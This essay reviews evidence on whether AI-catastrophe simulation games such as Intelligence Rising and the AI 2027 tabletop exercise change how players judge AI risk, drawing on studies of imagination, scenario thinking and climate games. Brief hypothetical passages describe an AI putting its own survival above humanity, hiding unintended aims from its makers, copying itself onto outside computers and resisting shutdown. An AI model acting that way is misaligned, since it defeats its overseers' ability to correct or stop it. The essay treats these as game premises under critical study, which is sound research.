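# Do simulation games change how people reason about AI catastrophe?

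## Simulation games and what it means for one to change someone's mind

In a simulation game, players make decisions and then see the consequences, as determined by a set of rules, a computer model or a human referee. Prussians developed such games in the late eighteenth century to teach military strategy, and people in business, medicine and education later adopted them (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*). Since 2017, researchers concerned about advanced AI have built games in which officials, students and staff of AI companies play the roles of governments and laboratories. The games cover a few imagined years, during which AI systems grow more capable and sometimes escape control.

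In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon spent playing a simulation game. A dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another represented all AI safety researchers, and Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined the AI's values, which required Adler to put the AI's survival above the good of humanity if the two conflicted. Each half-hour round covered a few months. A facilitator runs such a game and often decides what happens next. This one came from the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses human abilities by the end of 2027, and everyone played on the assumption that progress would be that fast.

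Adler reports a change of mind in the title, and designers of such games hope to cause one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped create a game called Intelligence Rising. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" as one of the game's purposes. Does playing have that effect on people in general, and do they judge the danger better afterwards?

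### Who decides the consequences

Types of simulation game differ most in who decides the consequences of a player's move. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play decision-makers responding to an unfolding scenario. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes small groups working through a complex case under time pressure, and names disaster response, public health and cybersecurity among the fields that train people this way. In a war game, human players oppose one another in a conflict or crisis. The two types overlap. The designers of Intelligence Rising call it a tabletop exercise, although its teams play governments and technology companies racing against each other.

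Both usually depend on a human referee. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to referee a game. The facilitator may rule on every move alone. Organisers who fear that players will doubt the facilitator's objectivity may appoint a "white cell", a group whose only role is to judge. Or the referee may use a matrix, a table that weighs the resources each side commits to an action. A human referee lets players try almost anything, but the consequences then depend on that referee's judgement. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that in the first two years of their AI game, outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's own "world model". They later added dice and a fixed tree of technologies, which makes sessions more alike, but the tree still reflects its designers' beliefs about AI.

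Recently, some organisers have given the job to language models, the AI systems that produce text. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects that the same machine-written text may then determine both what an actor attempts and "what becomes simulated reality". Matlin argues that such games should not inform policy unless they have a safety case that outsiders can audit.

When role-play is combined with a computer simulator, a tested model determines the outcomes instead of a human referee. In World Climate, players negotiate as national delegations and the facilitator enters their pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues report in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018) that C-ROADS closely reproduces the historical record from 1850. Players who distrust a result can change the model's assumptions and run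 it again.

In a choose-your-own-path story game, each choice leads to a passage written in advance, so players can't do anything the writer didn't foresee. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (Muradova and Beauvais, 2025) uses a game of this kind, in which the player lives through floods, fires and food shortages about a century from now. But thousands of people can play nearly the same game alone at home in under twenty minutes, which suits an experiment far better than a dozen people improvising around a table.

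These differences affect what a player can justifiably conclude from a game. When warming in World Climate turns out worse than the delegates expected, they have learned something about the climate, to the extent that the model is right. When the AI wins in a game like Adler's, the players have learned mainly what the facilitator and the other players believe. They could not have discovered that AI progress would be slow, because the organisers had fixed its pace. How the players behave may still be informative. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which groups who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine being in the other side's position. That is a reason to take seriously how players bargain and panic, but it doesn't support the referee's ruling on what an AI could do.

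### What might change in a player

Suppose a player leaves such a game convinced that an AI takeover is more likely than they had thought. Their risk perception has changed, meaning their judgment of how likely and how serious the danger is. They may also have a new causal model, meaning a picture of what leads to what and so of which actions would help. For example, they may now think the danger comes from AI systems building their successors, or from rivalry between the United States and China. They may also have a new policy preference, such as support for a treaty to pause development.

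Two players can become equally alarmed and still draw opposite conclusions because their causal models differ. One may conclude that the United States must build advanced AI before its rival does, and the other that both countries must stop. A survey that measured only alarm would record the same result for both.

Experiments with a relative of the story game show that a problem can come to feel closer to people's lives without a similar change in their support for related policies. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system with which people co-write a story about their own lives under an imagined event. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, co-writing made the problem feel closer to participants' lives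 by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, respectively (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Support for the matching policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, a difference that measuring closeness alone would have missed. Compared with co-writing a story about something unrelated, the science-funding increase was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

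A game can also do harm by encouraging fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled and nothing anyone does will change it. The opposite of fatalism is efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one, or one's group, can take it. A player who watches humanity lose whatever the humans try could come away more worried but less willing to act, which would look like a success on a questionnaire that measured only worry. Muradova and Beauvais partly addressed this problem by asking separately about beliefs, policy support, willingness to sign a petition, and a list of emotions that included helplessness. But they asked how helpless people had felt during the game, and someone can feel helpless for a quarter of an hour without coming to believe that nothing can be done.

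### Change and improvement

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and then heard a moderator raise counterarguments. The event was a talk rather than a game, but it is a rare case where opinion on AI extinction was measured before and after a single event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people, who were asked how probable extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Respondents' confidence also rose.

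Among audience members who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. People at all levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, which diverged during the evening, with the less familiar ending higher. If the talk had simply taught newcomers what experts already knew, we would expect the newcomers' estimates to start apart from the experts' and move toward them. It seems more likely that the talk persuaded people who had few objections ready, although ten self-described experts are too few to settle it.

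We usually judge forecasters by checking their predictions against what happened, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened and might leave no survivors. A second-best test is whether people who are more accurate on nearer-term questions are more or less worried about catastrophe. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) who had made predictions in 2022. With 38 of the 172 questions resolved, accuracy showed almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

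Some forecasts from the same tournament can be checked against what happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%. Someone who had played a game in 2022 that assumed fast AI progress, and believed that assumption, would have been closer to the truth on that question. But they would have been closer because they accepted a premise, and that would not make them right about extinction.

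A researcher who wants to show that players' reasoning has improved has to measure things that can be scored, such as forecasts that will resolve soon, or whether players can explain why a policy they favour would reduce the danger and name evidence that would lower their estimate of it. Greater alarm or confidence does not show improvement.

### How to tell whether the game did it

The cheapest design is the before-and-after survey, which puts the same questions to the same people on either side of play, with no comparison group. Rooney-Varga and colleagues used it for World Climate. They scored players' sense of urgency from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.74 to 0.79. To judge whether 0.05 is a lot, researchers divide it by the spread of the answers, here a standard deviation of 0.13:

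d = (0.79 − 0.74) ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.38

This is the effect size. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.38 means that the average player felt more urgency after the session than about 65% of players had before it. Dividing by the spread allows comparison between studies that use different scales, but it also makes a game look more powerful when its audience is like-minded. The same rise of 0.05 in an audience with twice the spread would give an effect size of 0.19.

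Several things can produce such a number even if the game had little effect, or make it a poor guide to how other people would respond. One is that many players are volunteers, who may already care about the subject. Some 56% of the World Climate players had chosen the session or a related course, and at Harvard 93% agreed before the talk began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another is drop-out. Only 42% of World Climate players gave usable answers to both surveys, and people who were bored or annoyed may be the most likely to leave early. Rooney-Varga and colleagues looked for both problems and found similar gains among players whose courses had required them to attend, and in sessions with high response rates. It is harder to rule out that players answer to please the organiser. After an hour or an afternoon with an organiser who plainly cares,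 players who see the same question again can guess which answer would be welcome. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces but does not remove it.

Regression to the mean is less obvious. Barnett and colleagues (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, define it as the tendency of unusually large or small measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average. Someone who gets an unusually low score because they misread a question or were in a bad mood will probably score higher next time, whatever happens in between. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, it is easy to mistake this for the effect of a programme without an equivalent comparison group.

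In World Climate, the third of players who began with the least urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the third who began with the most slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling, since people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Chance errors in the first survey could also explain it. If the session raised everyone by the average 0.05, and these errors added 0.05 to the bottom third's measured gain and took 0.06 from the top third's, the results would be the same 0.69 and 0.87. Such errors roughly cancel across a whole audience, so they don't undermine the average gain, but they may undermine the more attractive claim that play does most for the least concerned.

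A randomised experiment deals with much of this by letting chance decide who plays the game and who does something else. Moods, misreadings and the day's news then affect both groups alike, and the difference between them is the estimate of the game's effect. If the comparison group sits idle, that difference includes the effect of spending twenty minutes absorbed in any game, so researchers use a placebo game on an unrelated subject. Muradova and Beauvais had both groups read the same half-page about climate change, then had the comparison group play an aspiring hero who fights winged beasts on a fictional island. Researchers can do the same with texts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. The baseline passage was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

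People who have just played through a climate disaster can guess what the researchers hope to hear. A placebo game about fighting winged beasts does not control for this, because its players cannot guess it. Ashkinaze and colleagues controlled for it with a second comparison group, who read an expert's story on the same subject and could guess just as well.

### Why evidence from other subjects has to help

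Climate games have been studied in large surveys and randomised trials, but hardly anyone has run such experiments on AI games. The climate research can show whether playing stirs people's emotions and whether those emotions affect their policy preferences. It is less useful for judging whether players of AI games end up with more accurate beliefs, because AI has no equivalent of C-ROADS, the model that supplies World Climate's tested equations. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check a model against, so AI games rely on their designers' assumptions. Avin and colleagues say that their game speeds up AI progress, partly for drama, and that such a pace is "in no way certain". They tell players this in every debrief, the discussion after play in which people compare the game with the real world.

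Experts also disagree about how, or whether, an AI system would seize power, so a player who scores better on "understanding the risk" after an AI game may only have adopted the designer's side of an argument. Climate scientists, by contrast, agree that carbon dioxide keeps accumulating in the air for as long as emissions exceed removals, so a researcher can mark a player's answer on that point right or wrong.

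News events can also change people's minds between surveys. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum describes reading the arguments for years and finding them intellectually convincing, though they never felt real until a 2026 incident that the writer calls "the Hugging Face / OpenAI swarm thing". If that person had played a game around the time of the incident and filled in questionnaires before and after both, researchers would have attributed the change to the game. Rooney-Varga and colleagues guarded against outside events by holding each survey within a few minutes to several days of the session. But important AI news can break within several days, and a gap that short cannot show whether a change of mind lasts until the following month.

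## Why playing through a scenario could change beliefs, and bias them

A player can leave an AI game more worried without learning any new facts about AI. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who imagine an event then judge it more likely, and players of a simulation game spend hours imagining one set of events in detail. Some of the resulting change in belief is probably error. But people who have never imagined a danger may underrate it, in which case a game could make their beliefs more accurate.

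### Running the future in one's head

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often use a mental shortcut (a heuristic) to judge how likely an event is, by simulating it in their heads. For example, someone asked whether the United States will send troops to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields within ten years starts from the world as it is and tries to imagine how the intervention could come about. The more easily they can do this, the more likely the intervention seems.

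Before playing, someone may be able to imagine today's chatbots and a world run by machines, but nothing in between. A game gives the player a path from one to the other. Kahneman and Tversky thought scenarios were especially satisfying when the path to the ending was not obvious and the intermediate steps supplied it. After the game, the player can imagine the same sequence again in seconds.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people tend to rewrite a story by changing whatever they are attending to. Their experiments concerned the past, but this result matters for games. Students read about a Mr Jones, who was killed when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at an intersection, and completed a sentence beginning "If only". In the version where Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 students first wished that he had gone another way. Only 8 did when he had taken his usual route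 but left work early. Nobody wished that he had reached the intersection two or three seconds sooner, which would also have saved him. In another version, students answered on behalf of one of the two families. Of those who answered for the teenager's relatives, 68% removed the teenager from the scene, most often by keeping the keys out of his reach. Only 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned the teenager.

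In an AI game, each player focuses on one actor. Someone who played the US President may conclude that the White House could have prevented the disaster, while someone who played the head of an AI company may conclude that the company could have. Players' beliefs about what causes a catastrophe, and then their policy preferences, would depend on the role they played. If the organisers assigned roles at random, these differences would not be evidence about AI.

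Kahneman and Tversky also suggested some biases in how people judge scenarios, based only on informal observations. They expected people to judge a scenario by its least plausible step and pay little attention to how many steps it has. They also expected people to overrate stories that depend on dramatic events and underrate gradual change. A game that covers several years in an afternoon needs dramatic events, so its players may come to fear a sudden takeover more than a gradual loss of control, even if the gradual loss is more likely.

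### A chain of five steps

An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose an AI takeover requires five things. A company builds a system that can do research by itself, the system has aims its makers did not intend, the makers fail to notice, the system copies itself onto computers they don't control, and governments fail to shut it down. A player gives each step a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, so that one happening makes the others no more likely, the chance of all five is

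0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

Someone who judged the story by its least plausible step would say 50%. Now suppose the player sees all five steps happen in a game, and each becomes easier to imagine. If each rises to 70%, the chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

The player has changed each answer by only 20 percentage points, but the takeover has become more than five times as likely.

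The steps in a real catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. A company that misses its system's true aims will probably also be slow to notice an escape. The player should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the product of those probabilities may be well above 3% even before the game is played.

The same habits of mind can make people too calm. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways, each unlikely. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be a little over one in four. A player who has seen one of the ten, and sensibly judged it improbable, may feel reassured when they shouldn't. People also overrate plans because each step seems reasonable, although the chance of at least one fatal failure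 may be high. Anyone who trusts companies and governments to keep AI under control is relying on a plan of this kind.

### Experiments on imagining and explaining

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, directly tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. The two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, students who also explained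 the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it.

Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made more accurate forecasts. They were no better at judging elections, since they had imagined it only because Carroll asked them to. The football result suggests that imagining an outcome may change one forecast but not a closely related one, so a survey's conclusion can depend on which forecast it includes.

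Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a reason for the effect. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they weigh evidence and look for information in ways that favour the assumption, and they neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task in which people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it.

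If Koehler is right, players of AI games should become more confident in the premises as well as the ending. The organisers of Adler's game, for example, assumed that AI progress would be very fast, and everyone spent an afternoon acting as though it would be. Games must also be simple enough to play, which may make them more convincing. According to the psychologists Tešić and Hahn, research has found that people are more inclined to believe simple explanations.

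Explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who know it is imaginary. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide or given to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In a later study by another researcher, people who had explained a theory about society remained more confident in it a week later.

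Hirt and Markman then tested a remedy in three experiments, in which participants explained either one possible outcome or two. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. Explaining a second outcome seemed to lead people to consider others that nobody had mentioned. The results did not fit two simpler explanations, that participants averaged the two outcomes or that they became confused and ticked the middle of the scale. So after a game that ends in a takeover, asking players to explain how the same events could have ended differently should reduce the effect of having seen only one ending.

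### Why details make an event seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Koehler gave a mathematical account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

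P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of particular ways it could come true usually increases its support. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. For example, suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is 1 and their support for "AI doesn't" is 4. They judge the chance of catastrophe to be 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a list of particular catastrophes raises the first figure to 2, their answer becomes 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 33%. If they had instead read a list of ways things could go well, and this had raised the second figure to 6, their answer would have been 1 ÷ (1 + 6), or 14%. The event is the same in all three cases. An AI game that describes a takeover in detail but groups every other future under "the AI doesn't take over" unpacks only one side.

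The theory also implies that when people judge three or more rival outcomes separately, their answers will usually add up to more than 100%. Someone judging one outcome compares it with "anything else", which has less support than the other outcomes would have if they were listed, so each outcome seems more likely than it would beside a full list. With only two outcomes, the theory's formula makes the answers add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that people's answers for two outcomes can add up to more or less than 100%. That counts against the exact formula, but not against the finding that listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely.

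### Tetlock's experts

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a way to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that clients who imagine more futures will be less sure of the one they expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried such exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a Bet On It blog post about the book, their probabilities for rival outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

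Tetlock's explanation resembles Kahneman and Tversky's. An expert starts with the abstract idea that Canada might break up, then imagines specific events: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. The story is vivid and each step seems believable, so the expert finds it harder and harder to keep the alternatives in mind.

Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", experts who explain events through one big idea, from "foxes", who are flexible and tentative. Foxes usually forecast better. But *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another blogger's account on Overcoming Bias, reports that the scenarios made foxes less accurate and left hedgehogs' scores unchanged, because hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theories. Bet On It adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Expertise and an open mind therefore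 don't protect a player from this error, and an official who comes to an AI game ready to learn may be more prone to it than a colleague who dismisses the game's scenario.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on what happened in two countries. Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point. Had the vote gone the other way, experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked right. The total of 158% is at least 58 points too high whatever happened in Canada, because only one of the outcomes can occur. Checking the total is therefore a useful test for forecasts of AI catastrophe, where nobody can wait to see who was right. But the total doesn't show which estimates are wrong. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total to 100% and turn a 40% estimate into 25%, but the outcome that an expert imagined in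 most detail may need to be reduced by more than the rest.

Tetlock's results seem to conflict with those of Hirt and Markman, who found that considering more outcomes reduces bias. The form of the question may explain the difference. Hirt and Markman discuss outcomes along a single scale, such as a pupil's marks rising, staying the same or falling, where moving towards one outcome means moving away from another. Tetlock's experts could judge every outcome more likely at once. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, still recommend using scenarios, combined with explicit judgments of how probable each one is.

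### Stories and rules as arguments

Players also become absorbed in a good game, and absorption may itself change beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied absorption in stories in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They used "transportation" to mean a state in which a story takes up all of a reader's attention, feelings and mental images. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient murders a young girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story. Absorbed readers also found fewer false notes in the text. Telling people that a story was fiction generally didn't change how absorbed they became or what they believed afterwards.

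Readers who already agreed with the story may have been more absorbed in it. Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that reduced their absorption, and those readers' beliefs then agreed less with the story, which partly rules out this explanation. Their participants read stories, so the result may not apply to games. If it does, Avin and colleagues' practice of telling players that the game's fast pace is not certain may be less effective than they hope. But a debrief, unlike a label on a story, gives players time to argue with the scenario.

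Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a related error in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People discussing AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases to learn from. A forecaster would spread probability over many outcomes, but a scriptwriter has to choose one, and chooses it to make a good film. Yudkowsky argued that people can make this mistake without believing the films, because the images still come to mind and influence the discussion. The warning applies equally to games whose designers share his fears, since a player who reports that the AI escaped in the second year is reporting a facilitator's decision.

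A game's rules can also persuade players of a particular view. In *Persuasive Games* (2007), the game scholar Ian Bogost called this procedural rhetoric, meaning persuasion through rules and processes rather than words or pictures. One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, in which the player runs a fast-food company and finds it hard to stay in business without bribing officials and mistreating cattle. Players conclude for themselves that the industry is corrupt, but the industry's critics wrote the rules that lead them to that conclusion.

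In an AI game where a company loses a turn of progress for every turn it spends on safety, and the first company to build superintelligence wins, players will race and may conclude that competition makes companies reckless. They may be right, but if the designer had believed that customers prefer safe products and given careful companies more revenue, the same players would have concluded just as firmly that competition makes companies careful. A written rule is still easier to challenge than a hunch, because a player who thinks the trade-off is wrong can point to the rule and propose another.

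### How play could correct beliefs

The worry about bias is strongest if people start with roughly the right probability, but they may start much too low. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The errors also seemed to reflect how often people had encountered a cause and how memorable it was. A danger that has never happened, and that nobody has dramatised, could therefore get too little attention. Whether this applies to AI depends on the danger. Many people have seen a film about killer robots, but few have seen one about institutions slowly handing over their decisions to machines, so a game about the second has more to correct.

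*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgment, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and Delphi, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them when the event is rare and its impact high. Critics of scenarios therefore can't simply recommend forecasting as the better method. But the paper finds scenario planning problematic too, which is a reason to use several imperfect methods rather than to trust games.

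Some experts may also be too sure that events could have gone only one way. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theories and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. Someone who believes that governments always regain control of a dangerous technology might benefit from spending several hours playing through a scenario in which they fail, but this finding suggests that such a person is also the least likely to change their mind.

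The students in Carroll's experiments had no opponents. Someone planning alone how to contain a rogue AI meets only the obstacles they think of, whereas an opponent looks for others. The economist Thomas Schelling defended crisis games on these grounds in a dispute with Robert Levine in the 1960s. Suppose the people playing company executives hide an accident from the person playing the regulator, without being instructed to. The regulator has then learned something about how people behave under those incentives, and the designer's opinions can't fully explain the concealment because the designer didn't plan it. Green, Graefe and Armstrong found that role-play predicts decisions better than solitary imagination, which suggests that such lessons are often sound.

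Players also get feedback that can contradict their expectations, while people who imagine an event on their own do not. In World Climate, a delegate who expects modest pledges to be enough sees the projected warming and can try again. AI games offer less protection against error because the feedback comes from a facilitator, who won't correct mistakes they share with the players. But a well-informed facilitator can still correct simple mistakes, such as the belief that unplugging one computer would stop a system that has copied itself to thousands.

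### When a higher estimate is a correction

An event in a game is evidence of danger only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the danger were low. Suppose a player puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If an event in the game is twice as likely in a world where a takeover is coming as in one where it isn't, the player's odds should double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the facilitator decided in advance that the AI would win, the player would see it win in either world, so the victory is no reason to move from 10%.

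People can also correct their beliefs by thinking, without any new evidence. A player who assumed that someone would switch off a misbehaving system may realise during the game that the system could copy itself first. If their original 10% estimate depended on that assumption, they should raise it. Another player may have already allowed for copying. If watching it happen raises that player's estimate, they have counted the same consideration twice, but their questionnaire would look identical to the first player's.

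A researcher could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to two equally gripping games, one that ends in a takeover and one in which humans keep control. If each group's beliefs shift towards the ending it played, the ending is probably responsible, as in Carroll's election experiment. If both groups become more worried because the games showed them how a system might copy itself, they are more likely to have learned something.

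### What the theories predict

If imagination drives the change, players should think catastrophe more likely after a game even when they know the scenario is invented. They should also become more confident in premises the game did not test, such as fast AI progress. Their estimates should rise most for whatever the game showed in detail, and more for sudden disasters than for gradual ones. If researchers ask separately about several rival futures, the probabilities players give should add up to more after play than before. If the total stays near 100% because players lower some estimates as they raise others, Tetlock's result would not extend to games.

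The research on the Jones story implies that people who play different roles in the same session will favour different remedies. Researchers can easily test this by assigning roles at random. Hirt and Markman's experiments imply that players who explain a second plausible ending will become less sure of the one they saw. These findings don't show whether a player who thinks catastrophe more likely will then act or give up, which depends partly on whether they believe any action would work.

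If games correct beliefs, players should be able to name a move or obstacle they had not considered before and say which of their assumptions it overturned. They should do better on questions with checkable answers and become less confident in plans that failed under pressure from opponents. They should also keep their new estimates after hearing the best case for a different ending.

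## What designers and players of AI exercises report

The people who run AI exercises have watched hundreds of groups play. Their reports describe in detail what players did during a session and recommended at the end, but contain far less about what players believed beforehand or afterward.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an unstructured role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, and got its first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four teams, two playing states and two playing multinational technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), these might be China, the United States, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The teams are in something like a race to build what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake society. A full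 game takes four to five hours.

In each turn, a team divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a diagram showing which discoveries each product requires. It also chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players can describe, from a subsidy to a blockade. Every team chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, influence, military strength, and skill at attacking and defending computer networks).

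Suppose the Chinese and American teams agree to stop work on the most advanced systems. In the next turn, each must commit its researchers before seeing whether the other has stopped. If the Chinese team suspects cheating, it might spend one of its two actions on spying, which leaves one for everything else, including safety. The limit makes attention scarce, as it is for real ministers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain that dice help decide the ending, so a careful group can still be unlucky.

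### What three facilitators learned from 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, the game's three senior facilitators oversaw 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play. A specialist then used a set procedure, called structured elicitation, to draw out what they had learned from experience. The elicitation covered what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how the facilitators' own views had changed.

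They identified twelve recurring storylines. In many games, rivals reached international agreements that later came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises changed the course of AI development. Companies and their governments wanted different things. Axios adds that players who thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying its system, which has worried the developers more over time. Misinformation and bias also caused trouble in the games well before anyone built the most powerful AI.

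Some of these storylines follow partly from the rules. When teams must act in secret and at the same time, agreements are easy to break and hard to check, so players will often distrust one another. A team that is losing the technology race but still has plenty of hard power also has an obvious reason to attack. Nobody ordered the players to do so, and it is useful to know that intelligent people in that position sometimes choose to. But a game in which teams could inspect each other's laboratories might have produced fewer wars. A storyline that kept recurring after the designers changed such a rule would be better evidence about the real world.

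The designers could make such comparisons. CSER lists five versions of the game, including an online role-play, a tabletop role-play and an educational board game. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in-person play resumed in 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the game largely consistent over the period, so they treat the 43 games as a single set. Splitting them by version would leave few games in each group, but it could still show whether agreements collapsed mainly when players could not see each other's faces.

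The facilitators also reported that they had become more worried about races and war themselves, and had swung between pessimism and optimism. They know the game's assumptions better than anyone, which should protect them from taking an ending too literally, but they also refereed the events that worried them. A facilitator who believes that races lead to war will tend to rule that a provocation causes a crisis, and will then see another race lead to war. After dozens of games this can feel like a lot of experience, even though the same belief shaped every ruling.

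Events outside the game are another possible cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through the period, and heads of government began to discuss AI safety. Many researchers who never ran a game also changed their minds in those years. Separating the two causes would have required asking similar researchers the same questions in 2020 and 2024.

### What the facilitators could not see

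It is harder to establish what the players thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to places where they believe the game exposed participants to the complexity and uncertainty of governing AI, and the facilitators gave their impressions of what players came to believe. A facilitator who spends five hours with a group can see surprise, hear arguments and notice when a team abandons its strategy. But a player may change strategy only because the game rewards it, and a player who found the exercise silly may not say so, out of politeness.

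The designers' aims also affect what they would count as success. They want to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. CSER lists making such risks feel more plausible among the game's purposes, and also presents the game as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. Making catastrophe feel more plausible may serve both aims when the player is a minister who has never considered the danger, but a good stress test should make it feel less plausible to a player who arrives convinced that it is certain. A facilitator looking for raised awareness might not notice that this player's judgment had improved.

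In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate evaluation of the game's participants by Mani and colleagues, which would be the most direct evidence on whether the game changes players' beliefs. They still called it forthcoming when the journal *Futures* published their paper in February 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared. Without it, the best support is the designers' own judgment. After more than 30 test events with between 3 and 70 participants each, Avin and colleagues called role-play a promising way to explore AI futures and to train people to think about them, though they described those findings as preliminary.

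### How premises decide endings

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs a looser exercise. In the session that Adler joined, players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security to decide what their characters would do. *AI 2027* has two endings. Self-improving AI goes terribly for humanity in one but not the other, depending on choices by influential groups such as the American and Chinese governments. The exercise lets players look for other possibilities.

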